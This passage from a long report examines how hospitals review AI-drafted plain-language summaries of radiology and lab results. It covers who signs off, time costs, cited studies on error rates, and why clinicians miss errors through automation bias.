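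Memorial Hermann reported these figures in a press release, and they do not come from a randomized comparison. Suppose clinicians tend to use Art's draft for a normal cholesterol test but write their own comment about a new lung nodule. Patients in the Art group would then send fewer questions even if the drafts made no difference. Memorial Hermann also doesn't say what it compared the Art messages with. A 32 percent drop from results with no comment would be much less impressive than the same drop from comments that clinicians wrote themselves.

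Even a real drop in messages could come from false reassurance rather than good explanation. A patient who reads that most spots like hers are harmless has less reason to write to her doctor than one who reads "indeterminate". To tell which caused the drop, a hospital would have to check what patients understood and whether they came to their follow-up scans.

At least one Stanford clinician saw the opposite effect. After receiving AI-drafted explanations, patients wrote back with more questions, which the clinician had to answer, and the clinician started using the tool less. The additional questions might mean that the drafts were confusing, or that patients now understood enough to ask.

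A hospital could settle much of this by showing the draft for a random half of results and hiding it for the rest. Clinicians would still decide what to send, but the two groups would be alike at the start, so a difference in later messages would be much easier to attribute to the tool.

### Approval at the radiologist's workstation

Radiologists usually work with the images on one set of screens and the report on another. They dictate the findings, correct the text and sign. A hospital can add sign-off for an AI summary by having the reporting software draft the summary after dictation and display it beside the report. The radiologist then reads the two together, checks any doubtful phrase against the scan, edits the summary and approves both.

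The software has to draft the summary from the final wording of the report. Suppose the radiologist generates the summary, then measures the nodule again and changes "6 mm" in the report to "9 mm". Unless the software redrafts the summary or warns him, the woman will read two different sizes. The same problem can arise after he signs, if he finds an older scan and adds to the report that the nodule hasn't grown in three years. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes the report and a senior radiologist revises it, so the software should draft the summary from the senior's version.

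A radiologist can also sign the report at once and review the summary later. This avoids delaying the report, which the ordering clinician may need urgently. But by the end of a shift he has closed the images and read dozens of other scans. Unless he reopens the images, he is only comparing the summary with the report, and he has lost much of the advantage of having read the scan himself.

Some reporting software can already attach a patient-friendly summary to a report, and Panner, the Intelerad executive, told Hardner that radiologists can specify how they want it to work. His company sells imaging software, so he has an interest in radiologists adopting these features.

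NYU Langone Health tried something similar before language models could draft the explanations. Orenstein (2022), in *Reading the Audience*, describes a pilot that began in September 2021, in which radiologists recorded short videos for patients within their image-viewing software. The videos appeared in MyChart with the written report. At first each video took an average of four minutes to make, but short reusable clips cut this to 30 to 40 seconds. Patients who answered a survey rated the videos 4.7 out of 5 for helping them understand their findings, although the team received only 101 surveys for 864 viewed reports.

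Over four months, 105 radiologists made 3,763 videos. This is about two per radiologist per week, whereas a radiologist may read 30 to 40 CT or MRI scans in a day. The pilot shows that radiologists can explain results from their workstations, but not that they would do so for every patient.

### The Emory study

At Emory, radiologists edited summaries written by GPT-5, a much newer model than most researchers have tested. Hanzhou Li, a resident physician, led the study, which appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to the radiology website RT Medical, his team enrolled 100 patients on a hospital's outpatient imaging floor in the summer of 2025, before their scans.

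GPT-5 summarized each patient's report, and a radiologist on the team edited the summary. The patient then received an email with a login to a web application that showed the edited summary, medical terms the patient could click for an explanation, and an AI-generated video based on the summary. Afterward, patients filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales, and those who completed it received a $15 gift card.

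Patients' median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5. Asked which feature helped most, 48 percent chose the summaries.

The improvement is hard to interpret. Patients rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether it was correct. They also signed up before their scans, so the earlier rating may describe their experience of radiology reports in general. The starting score of 4 is surprisingly high, given that patients in the pooled studies rated the understandability of original reports at 2.16 on average. The Emory patients may have been unusually confident readers, or the question may have prompted higher ratings.

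Every patient received an edited summary, so we can't tell from the scores what the radiologists' editing contributed. The edits are more informative. On average, radiologists removed 24.75 words from each summary and added 0.13. The woman's summary has 77 words, so a cut of that size would remove almost a third of it. RT Medical says the radiologists were removing surplus wording and possible hallucinations, but the average doesn't separate the two, because deleting a long-winded explanation of emphysema can change the word count as much as deleting an invented diagnosis.

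The Emory radiologists added oddly few words, an average of 0.13 per summary, or about 13 across all 100 summaries. Repairing an omission requires adding words, and restoring "The radiologist recommends another scan in 6 to 12 months" would take ten. The radiologists can therefore have restored hardly any missing findings or recommendations.

In the Munich trial, radiologists found omissions in 7 of 100 reports. GPT-5 may leave out less than Llama 3.3, the model used in Munich. But the Emory radiologists may also have concentrated on what to cut and missed omissions, which are hard to notice when the rest of the summary reads well.

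Another hospital cannot assume that its summaries would need the same amount of editing. Naidu and colleagues identified 28 studies of patient summaries in supervised workflows and found that the amount of revision varied with the clinical context. A department that scans mostly cancer patients may have to do much more than cut text from its summaries.

### What each reviewer can check

The radiologist knows the scan best, but the ordering clinician usually knows more about the patient. The table shows how this difference applies to four faulty sentences about the woman's chest CT.

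| Sentence in the draft | Radiologist | Ordering clinician |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a small spot in your left lung." | Has just seen the spot in the right lung | Has to notice that the report names the other lung |
| "The spot is benign." | Knows why he called it indeterminate | Can see that the report calls it indeterminate |
| "Most spots this small are harmless." | May not know about the kidney cancer | Knows that she has had kidney cancer |
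| "You should see a lung specialist within two weeks." | Knows that he did not recommend it | Knows whether a referral makes sense |

Neither Stanford nor Emory compared the two kinds of reviewer, so these expectations are plausible but untested. The radiologist who used "DD" to keep a diagnosis open would see at once that ChatGPT had misread it. An ordering clinician might misread it the same way and approve the mistake.

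The ordering clinician is better placed to check what the draft says about next steps. Follow-up recommendations were the most common kind of addition in the Stanford stress test. A radiologist can see that a recommendation isn't in the report and delete it, but only someone who knows the treatment plan can tell whether it is right anyway, or replace it with the date of an appointment the office has already made.

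In *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, the American College of Radiology warns patients that the AI may not understand why their provider ordered the test. It does not say whether the provider or the radiologist should review the summary, and it tells patients with questions to talk to either one.

The ordering clinician may also be better at explaining. In a survey analysis described by the medical reference service epocrates, patients' understanding of their results was most strongly associated with good existing communication with their clinicians. That association may partly reflect other differences between patients, such as education or health. Still, a doctor who has met the woman can guess whether "indeterminate" will terrify her, and can mention their conversation about her father's lung cancer.

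These advantages are smaller in ordinary hospital practice. The ordering clinician might be an emergency physician who met the woman once and went off shift before the report arrived, or a colleague covering the regular doctor's inbox. One Stanford clinician found the drafts especially useful when covering a colleague's inbox, which is also when the reviewer knows least about the patient. Radiologists can also open the patient's record, and may well have found the kidney cancer there before they wrote the report.

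### Radiologists disagree about the job

Some radiologists want to explain results themselves. Keith Hentel, executive vice chair of radiology at NewYork-Presbyterian Weill Cornell Medical Center, advocates direct conversations between radiologists and patients, according to Hardner. Michael Recht, who led the NYU video project, told Orenstein that such explanations can help radiologists build relationships with patients, many of whom don't know what a radiologist does. But Recht considers the videos unsuitable for highly complex or potentially life-threatening findings. A mistaken or badly worded explanation would matter most for patients with those findings.

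Cree Gaskin, a radiologist at the University of Virginia, objects to the extra work, citing a national shortage of radiologists and growing numbers of scans. He said that even four minutes per patient would be too much. Christopher Roth, a radiologist at Duke University, supports patient-friendly reports but acknowledged that providing them "isn't reimbursed".

Tessa Cook of the University of Pennsylvania said that writing for two audiences could contribute to burnout. She doubted that a radiologist could communicate much in 30 seconds beyond telling a patient with a simple scan that nothing looked worrying. But she also said that more contact with patients might make the work more satisfying for people who spend all day looking at screens.

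All four spoke to Orenstein in 2022, before hospitals could have a language model write the first draft. Such drafts remove most of the writing Gaskin objected to, but not the checking. They also don't resolve the objection of radiologists who see themselves as the "doctor's doctor", because those radiologists object to the role itself.

The 52 Yale radiologists who answered an eight-question survey for *Release of complex imaging reports to patients* were divided even about a system that would include their own review. More than 90 percent acknowledged that the average patient can't easily understand a radiology report. Yet just under half supported AI translation with a manual check by radiologists, and only 23 percent supported it without one, according to Health Imaging's *Do large language models help or hinder workflows related to radiology reports?*. According to the same article,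 radiologists have little incentive to take on the task, given their existing responsibilities.

Several of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* warned against sending unreviewed AI-generated results straight to clinicians or patients, because this could cause unnecessary anxiety or unwarranted follow-up procedures. They were talking about AI in radiology generally, including programs that interpret images. A summary of a signed report carries less risk, since a radiologist has already made the diagnosis.

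A small test at Harvard Medical School suggests that some radiologists also care about who speaks to the patient first. Five radiologists assessed ten videos made by ReXplain, software that turns a CT report into an explanation by an animated presenter. In 80 percent of their answers, they said they would be comfortable giving the video to patients, but this fell to 60 percent when the patient would see it before a visit, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2025). They judged that every video identified the important findings correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. With only five radiologists, one or two people could account for it.

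RT Medical's *The ACR decided to explain AI before patients ask* reports that large hospital networks often switch on automated summaries without involving the radiologist who signed the report. The radiologist may then learn from a patient's phone call that the portal has been offering a simplified version of the report.

The ordering clinician is probably the more practical reviewer for most hospitals. Clinicians already have to open the result, and many write a comment, so a draft can replace some of their typing. Radiologists rarely write to patients, so every review is extra work for them. Hospitals have little choice for laboratory results, because the ordering clinician usually interprets them.

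This argument is about labor, not accuracy. For a cancer follow-up scan, where a wrong word about growth could change what a patient believes about her treatment, a hospital has good reason to pay for the radiologist to check the explanation. It could also ask the radiologist to approve the description of the scan and the ordering clinician to add the next steps. That would combine their knowledge, but two people would have to act before the patient received anything.

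### When nobody acts on the draft

If a Stanford physician ignores a draft, the tool doesn't send it, and the patient gets the result without an explanation. The same would happen under radiologist sign-off if a radiologist signed the report without approving the summary. The woman would see the word "indeterminate" in her report and wouldn't be told that a plainer version was waiting for approval.

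A patient might read her doctor's silence as good news, since many people assume that a doctor who has seen something worrying will call. But the doctor may not have opened the result, or may have opened it without having time to comment. In Memorial Hermann's system, Art drafts the explanation while the clinician reviews the result, so an unopened result may have no draft.

Patients who struggle with the original report lose the most when a clinician doesn't add a comment. If the result is straightforward, most patients may not need one, but about a third of those who look at their results early don't feel they understand them well.

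Unused drafts also distort the safety figures. The hospital in the earlier example produces 1,000 summaries a week, 9 of them with a clinically significant error. If its clinicians sent only half of the drafts, chosen without regard to quality, four or five of the bad summaries would never reach a patient, even if the clinicians corrected nothing. A hospital that counted only the errors in sent messages might credit its reviewers with catching the rest, when those errors were avoided only because 500 patients received no explanation.

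The hospital can remind clinicians about drafts awaiting sign-off or pass the drafts to a colleague. An absent ordering clinician's drafts could go to whoever is covering. A second radiologist could take over a colleague's summary, but would have to reopen the scan to check anything beyond the wording. The hospital shouldn't hold back the source report to force a decision, because the ordering clinician needs it and the information-blocking rules would probably prohibit the delay.

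The software could also send any draft that nobody had approved by a deadline of, say, two days. Every patient would then get an explanation, but the unreviewed ones would come mostly from the clinicians with the fullest inboxes, who would also have the least time to answer a patient alarmed by a mistake.

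## The time that review takes

Checking an AI summary saves a clinician time only if it replaces a task that would have taken longer. Suppose the woman's doctor would have spent two minutes typing a comment about her nodule. If he can check and correct a draft in one minute, he saves a minute. The radiologist who read her scan would have written nothing for her, so the same check would add a minute to his work.

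Ordering clinicians can lose time too, because without drafts they don't comment on every result. For example, a doctor who gets 100 results and comments on 40 of them, at two minutes each, spends 80 minutes. If the software drafts a comment on all 100 and he spends a minute on each, he needs 100 minutes. Sixty more patients get an explanation, which may well be worth the extra 20 minutes. The 42 percent of Stanford respondents who felt motivated to comment more often may have been taking on this extra work.

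### Timings from San Diego and Groningen

The most useful measurements come from a closely related task, answering patients' portal messages using AI drafts. As with a summary, the clinician reads the draft, decides whether to trust it, edits it and sends it.

UC San Diego Health was one of the first health systems to try Epic's drafts. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 primary care physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who hadn't volunteered, served as a comparison group. The researchers timed 10,679 replies using the record system's logs.

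Reading took longer with the drafts. In the group that got them immediately, the median time between opening a message and starting a reply rose from 26 to 31 seconds. After adjusting for differences between the groups and changes over time, the researchers estimated the increase at 21.8 percent. Writing time fell by an estimated 5.9 percent, which could easily be chance, and replies became 17.9 percent longer. The researchers had designed the study to detect a 20 percent time saving, so they could have missed a small one. In UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*, co-author Marlene Millen called the lack of a time saving a surprise.

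One of the drafts shows how review time went to reading text that the physician then discarded. A patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the software produced a 103-word reply that suggested an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician had to read the whole reply, but she kept only the first sentence, which said she was glad the knee was better, and replaced the rest with advice to come in for an examination first.

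*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, answered in 2024. It groups the replies by what the clinician did with the draft. The table gives median times, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
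|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

A usable draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading, so the total time hardly changed. A draft that the clinician mostly threw away seems to have been slightly worse than no draft, although the differences in total time were small. These clinicians also chose when to start from the draft, presumably when it looked good, whereas a reviewer has to check every summary.

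### Drafts that nobody uses

Unused drafts also take time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply. The study still found that turnaround was 6.76 percent shorter with AI drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and warns that reviewing drafts may cancel it out.

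More recent results are just as mixed. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a retrospective study in which turnaround became longer after clinicians adopted a drafting tool, even though using the drafts was associated with faster replies. After-hours work didn't fall. Turnaround can become longer despite the faster replies if clinicians use the drafts for easy messages and lose time reading the drafts they reject.

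Review time also depends on the kind of edit. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that Poursoltan and colleagues found that changes to clinical interpretation took physicians the most time per message, while scheduling changes took more time in total because they were so common. An AI summary of a scan contains a great deal of interpretation and little scheduling, so each correction is likely to be slow.

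Clinicians often feel that drafts help even when measurements show no time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians perceived a lighter burden. The Stanford clinicians' estimate of 1.1 minutes saved per result is also a perception, and a measured figure might well be smaller. Memorial Hermann's figure of nine seconds per comment is closer to what researchers have measured elsewhere. A lighter mental load is still a benefit, but it doesn't give clinicians time to see more patients.

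A randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital had similarly uncertain results with documents for other doctors. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports that physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote from scratch, though the difference could be due to chance. They took longer over referrals. Only 17 physicians completed the trial, and they worked on simulated patients.

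### The Dartmouth study

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented a study that seemed to show that flawed drafts add to physicians' work, though they didn't time anyone. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that correcting a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply unaided, and leaves measuring the time to future work. The hospital system they worked with didn't allow their models to draft replies to live messages.

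*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing an AI draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's own reply. A program split the reply into sentences and looked for each one's content in the draft. Missing content counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and leftover content in the draft counted as a deletion. The researchers combined the two into a score between 0 and 1, which they read as the share of editing that the draft would save.

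The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt, scored 0.26. About a fifth of its text matched what the clinician had written, and it covered 43 percent of the clinician's reply. A clinician would have to delete much of a draft like that. Simpler models without special training included a medical assessment in 89 percent of their replies and a treatment plan in 82 percent, compared with 34 and 19 percent of clinicians' replies.

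The researchers then used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and it scored 0.24. A competent colleague's draft would therefore have saved slightly less editing than Gemini's. Much of the predicted editing must come from differences between clinicians rather than from errors, so making drafts more accurate will not remove it.

Explanations of results probably need less rewriting than replies to patients' messages, because the source report determines most of what they say. Two doctors answering a patient with nausea may ask different questions, but two doctors explaining the woman's report would both mention the 6 mm spot and the follow-up scan. They might still disagree about whether to call the spot harmless, and the Stanford clinician whose drafts didn't sound like "me" would still edit for style.

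Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with say drafts save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He thinks a clinician who has to change 75 percent of a draft may be better off starting over, and guesses that the benefit is substantial only when less than 30 percent needs changing. The Groningen times roughly fit these estimates, since the drafts that clinicians mostly discarded took longest.

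### What 300,000 reports would cost

AI-written summaries save radiologists no writing time, so all the time they spend checking them is added work. In a department with 30 radiologists that produces 300,000 reports a year, checking each summary for 60 seconds would take 5,000 hours a year. A full-time radiologist works perhaps 1,750 hours a year, so the checking would take up about three full-time posts.

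| Time per summary | Hours a year | Full-time posts | Minutes per radiologist per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,667 | 1 | 13 |
| 60 seconds | 5,000 | 3 | 40 |
| 120 seconds | 10,000 | 6 | 80 |

Reading the woman's 77-word summary once takes about 20 seconds at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. A 20-second review therefore leaves no time to look back at the source report or change a word. Sixty seconds is enough to compare the two texts and delete a sentence. A radiologist might need 120 seconds for a cancer follow-up with a dozen measurements, or for any summary he has put off until he no longer remembers the scan well.

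At the pooled rate of 0.9 percent, 2,700 of the 300,000 summaries would contain a clinically significant error. Even if reviewers caught every one, the department would spend nearly two hours of radiologists' time per error. At the 4 percent rate of severe factual errors in the Munich trial, that would fall to 25 minutes. Two hours is a lot of time to spend stopping one misleading explanation, but 25 minutes seems reasonable if it keeps a cancer patient from misreading the state of her disease.

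Better drafts need less editing, but reviewers still have to read them. *Agentic LLM Workflows for Generating Patient-Friendly Medical Reports* (2024) describes an early test in which using several AI steps in sequence cut the share of patient-friendly radiology reports that needed edits from 68.75 to 18.75 percent. A reviewer would still have to read every report, because nothing marks the ones that need edits. Newer models also seem to reduce editing. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reports that clinicians expected to do less editing on replies from two models run by their own institution than on Epic's drafts. That comparison used only 51 messages, and the researchers still wanted a person to review every reply.

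Reviewers may also spend less time on each draft as drafts improve. But some of that speed would come from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, so a department that plans for 20-second checks should consider how well they would catch errors.

### Longer summaries

Plain language takes more words, so "mild emphysema" in the woman's source report became 17 words in her summary. Alabed and colleagues found that simplified reports were often longer than the originals because models add definitions and analogies. They warn that the length also burdens the clinicians who review the reports.

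In one study of dental X-ray reports, ChatGPT's simplified versions averaged 303 words, up from 201 in the originals, according to *Artificial intelligence applications in automated dental report generation*. Reading the additional 102 words takes about 25 seconds. Over 300,000 summaries a year, that adds up to more than 2,100 hours, or more than one full-time post, excluding time spent on corrections.

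In Groningen, total time rose with length even among drafts that clinicians largely kept, from 117 seconds for short messages to 144 for medium ones and 198 for long ones. The time before clinicians began editing was almost the same for all three, at 53 to 56 seconds, although the long drafts had about three times as many words as the short ones. Clinicians apparently didn't read a long draft closely until they were already editing it. If a summary seems to need no editing, they might not read it closely at all.

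A word limit is probably the easiest way to cut review time. The breast imaging study limited summaries to 50 words, which take about 13 seconds to read. However, short summaries have to leave something out, and the reviewer then has to go back to the source report to decide whether the omission matters.

### Is universal review impractical?

Alabed and colleagues write that a clinician could check every AI summary before release, but that the added workload might make this impractical in most radiology settings. They had no evidence from real-world use to settle the question. Whether review is practical depends a good deal on the kind of scan.

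For plain X-rays, their doubt looks justified. Five radiologists took an average of 34.2 seconds to read a chest X-ray unaided and 19.8 seconds with an AI-drafted report, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. A 60-second check of the patient's summary would take longer than the reading. The 14 seconds saved by the AI draft would cover less than a quarter of one check for any department hoping to make up the time this way.

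The three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* were slower, taking an average of 114 seconds to write a chest X-ray report without AI and 105 seconds with it, though one of them took longer with AI. Even for them, a one-minute check would increase the time per report by about half.

Review adds proportionally less time to a complex CT or MRI. If a radiologist spends 15 minutes on a cancer follow-up scan, another minute to review the summary adds less than 7 percent. Summaries of these scans are also the hardest to get right. A department that reads mostly CT and MRI could review every summary if it had the money and enough radiologists, though the radiologists may be harder to find than the money.

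Patients will never open many of the summaries. Researchers at Stanford and Duke offered families interactive, simplified versions of children's imaging reports, made with an older kind of language software. Families opened them for 19.7 percent of MRI scans, 18.9 percent of CT scans and only 5.4 percent of X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*. At those rates, a hospital that spent a minute checking each summary would spend over 5 minutes for every CT summary opened and more than 18 minutes for every X-ray summary opened. More patients would presumably read a short text placed directly beside the report, so the review time per summary read would probably be lower.

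Ordering clinicians open the results anyway. Reviewing every AI-written explanation becomes impractical for them mainly when the software also drafts explanations for the many normal results they would otherwise have dismissed with a click.

### Calls and messages

Supporters of review can reply that a minute spent on a clear explanation saves a longer phone call later. This is a fair argument, and a hospital can test it by comparing the time spent on review with the time saved on calls.

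Checking 100 summaries at a minute each takes 6,000 seconds. A clinician in Groningen needed a median of 157 seconds to answer a message from scratch, so the summaries would have to prevent 38 messages to save as much time as the review takes. If summaries cut messages by 32 percent, as Memorial Hermann reports, patients would need to have been sending about 119 messages per 100 results beforehand, and few departments can have so many. With 20-second checks, the break-even point falls to about 40 messages per 100 results, which is still a lot for routine tests.

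Phone calls are more promising because they take longer. If a call about a result takes a nurse or doctor ten minutes, the 100 summaries need to prevent only ten calls. A good explanation probably helps most with the worrying results that lead to long calls.

There is little evidence that AI summaries prevent many questions. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* describes a randomized study in which 61 patients compared an MRI report with an AI summary of it. The patients found the summaries much easier to understand, but in the group with a simple case, the summary reduced follow-up questions only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. The study didn't count calls or messages to a clinic.

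Experience with portals also suggests caution. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that messages written by patients rose 153 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that office visits rose too. Making it easier to write to a doctor evidently didn't keep patients out of the office. An explanation that teaches the woman the word "nodule" may likewise give her something new to ask about.

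The argument also credits review with preventing calls that the summary itself prevents. An unreviewed summary would prevent most of the same calls without taking anyone's time. Review prevents additional calls only where it improves the text, for instance by removing a sentence about a biopsy that would have frightened a patient into calling. And if radiologists do the checking, their department spends the time while the ordering clinician's office gets fewer calls.

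### How long patients wait

Almost all of the time that patients wait is time the draft spends in a queue. A one-minute check is a tiny part of the three or four days that patients typically waited in the randomized trial Naidu and colleagues describe. Drafting is also quick. On one day in January 2024, Epic's reply drafts at San Diego appeared after an average of 55 seconds.

A hospital can therefore shorten the wait without reducing the work, for example by having radiologists approve the summary when they sign the report. But radiologists still need enough time to check every summary. The department with 300,000 reports a year produces about 1,200 summaries per working day. If its radiologists have time to check only 1,150, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after four weeks 1,000 patients are waiting. Unless someone reviews at weekends, a summary of a Friday evening scan also waits until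 Monday.

Most patients will have seen the result by then (68.6 percent in the New York University team's analysis). 2 Minute Medicine's *Many patients using patient portals may not fully understand results* reports that in the same analysis, of 4,982 adults, only 6.6 percent said they understood their results poorly. Most of the third of early readers who did not understand their results "well" therefore evidently place themselves somewhere in between. But patients were judging their own understanding, and someone who takes "unremarkable" to be a bad finding about her lungs may not know that she has misread it.

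Patients with better digital skills were 24 percent more likely to view their results and 37 percent less likely to report poor understanding. So the patients who most need a summary are somewhat less likely to have opened the result before the summary arrives. A delay of a day or two affects them less than it affects confident patients who open their results within the hour, although those patients also need the summary less.

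The usefulness of a late summary depends on what the patient has to do next. The woman with the nodule doesn't need another scan for at least six months, so a summary that arrives on the third day still tells her about it in plenty of time. It can also correct anything a chatbot got wrong on the first evening. But by then she may have worried for three days about the word "indeterminate", and if she has already called the office, the summary hasn't saved the staff any work. If she has an appointment on the second day, her doctor will explain the scan in person, and she can use the summary as a reminder at home. For an urgent finding, such as a dangerously high potassium level, someone has to phone the patient, even if a summary could arrive within the hour.

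## How many errors reviewers catch

Clinician review protects patients only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages and missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Because the drafts were message replies, the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI summaries. Studies of the summaries themselves mostly record what reviewers changed, not what they missed.

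### Four planted errors

The experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 under the title *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. It was a simulation with 20 practicing physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

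- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. On average, a physician missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

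Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65 percent left each error in place, at least a fifth must have changed something else and still missed the error. A hospital therefore can't take an edited draft as proof that the clinician checked it.

Afterward, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. A hospital can evidently learn very little about how many errors its reviewers catch by asking them how well the system works.

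The experiment was small, with only twenty physicians and four errors. The task was also harder in one respect than checking an AI summary, because the physicians had to recognize ketoacidosis from a description of symptoms, whereas the doctor of the woman with the lung nodule can find "right upper lobe" in the source report. But most of the physicians also missed the typo, which they could have spotted without making a diagnosis.

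### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can persist even when contrary evidence is clearly visible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

Sánchez takes the clearest measurement from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

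The drop would probably be smaller in practice, where wrong suggestions are rarer and mistakes affect patients. Pathologists face a similar risk when AI helps them read slides, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable.

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language encourages automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. Errors from older speech recognition software are often easier to notice, because a misheard word can turn a sentence into nonsense. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That reduction of about 88 percent is far larger than the physicians achieved with the portal replies. A language model's mistakes read like the rest of its prose,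 so an incorrect "The spot is benign" is as smooth as an accurate "The scan cannot show for certain what the spot is."

A hurried reviewer is likely to check only whether a summary sounds right, because checking it properly means comparing every sentence with the source report. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies showing that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complex, so reviewers would probably miss more errors in a summary of a cancer follow-up with a dozen measurements than in one of a normal chest X-ray.

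A low error rate also makes reviewers less attentive. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though the experiment's error rate was more than 20 times the 0.9 percent rate of clinically significant errors in AI summaries. At 0.9 percent, a clinician who checks 20 summaries a day will see one such error about every five or six working days. A clinician who notices only one in three will go more than three weeks between catches, which will give them reason to think they can read faster.

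### Checking against a source

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three of the co-authors, all clinicians, served as reviewers. They read AI summaries of medical conversations and hospital stays alongside the source text, highlighted important source sentences that the summaries had left out, and edited the summaries.

In the 38 reviews without software help, the three clinicians highlighted 50.4 percent of the omissions overall, with individual rates of 70, 63 and 20 percent. The study had asked them to look for omissions, and they spent about 11 minutes on each document, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, the woman's nine-sentence CT report would take about 75 seconds, so a radiologist who allows a minute per summary would be working slightly faster than these clinicians.

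The 50.4 percent depends on GPT-5's labels for which omissions were important. Those labels matched only 15.2 percent of the sentences the clinicians highlighted, so some of the "missed" omissions may be sentences that a reasonable doctor would leave out.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists did somewhat better. The twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8 percent of missing words, with individual rates from 42 to 92 percent. But a reader could detect those missing words from the text alone, which isn't true of the follow-up scan missing from the woman's summary.

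Radiologists may find more errors when looking for them is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports, some of which contained planted errors. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading in reports with five to seven planted errors, and only three errors in total across 32 readings of reports with none. These figures don't give a catch rate, because some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones.

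The same radiologists judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. This makes any catch rate hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves "Most spots this small are harmless" may have overlooked the sentence or may have read it and thought it acceptable.

There is less direct evidence on patient summaries. The corrections in Munich and at Emory show only the errors that radiologists caught. In the randomized trial that Naidu and colleagues describe, 80 percent of summaries needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements, while in observational studies fewer than 10 percent needed revision. Differences in models and reports could explain much of this gap, but reviewers in the observational studies may also have let through sentences that the trial's reviewers would have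 deleted.

### Drafts that go out unchanged

A hospital can easily count how many AI summaries its clinicians approve without edits, but the number is hard to interpret. Most of the summaries contain no serious error, so even a perfect reviewer would approve many of them unchanged.

Clinicians edit nearly all the AI-drafted portal replies they use, though this is again indirect evidence. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with little or no editing. In another study in the review, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts for invented cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

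Clinicians keep more of a draft once they decide it is usable. In Groningen, those who kept at least a tenth of a draft typically retained 86 percent of its words, according to Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues. The hospital's software required them to open a draft as a reply before sending it, but this doesn't guarantee that they read it carefully.

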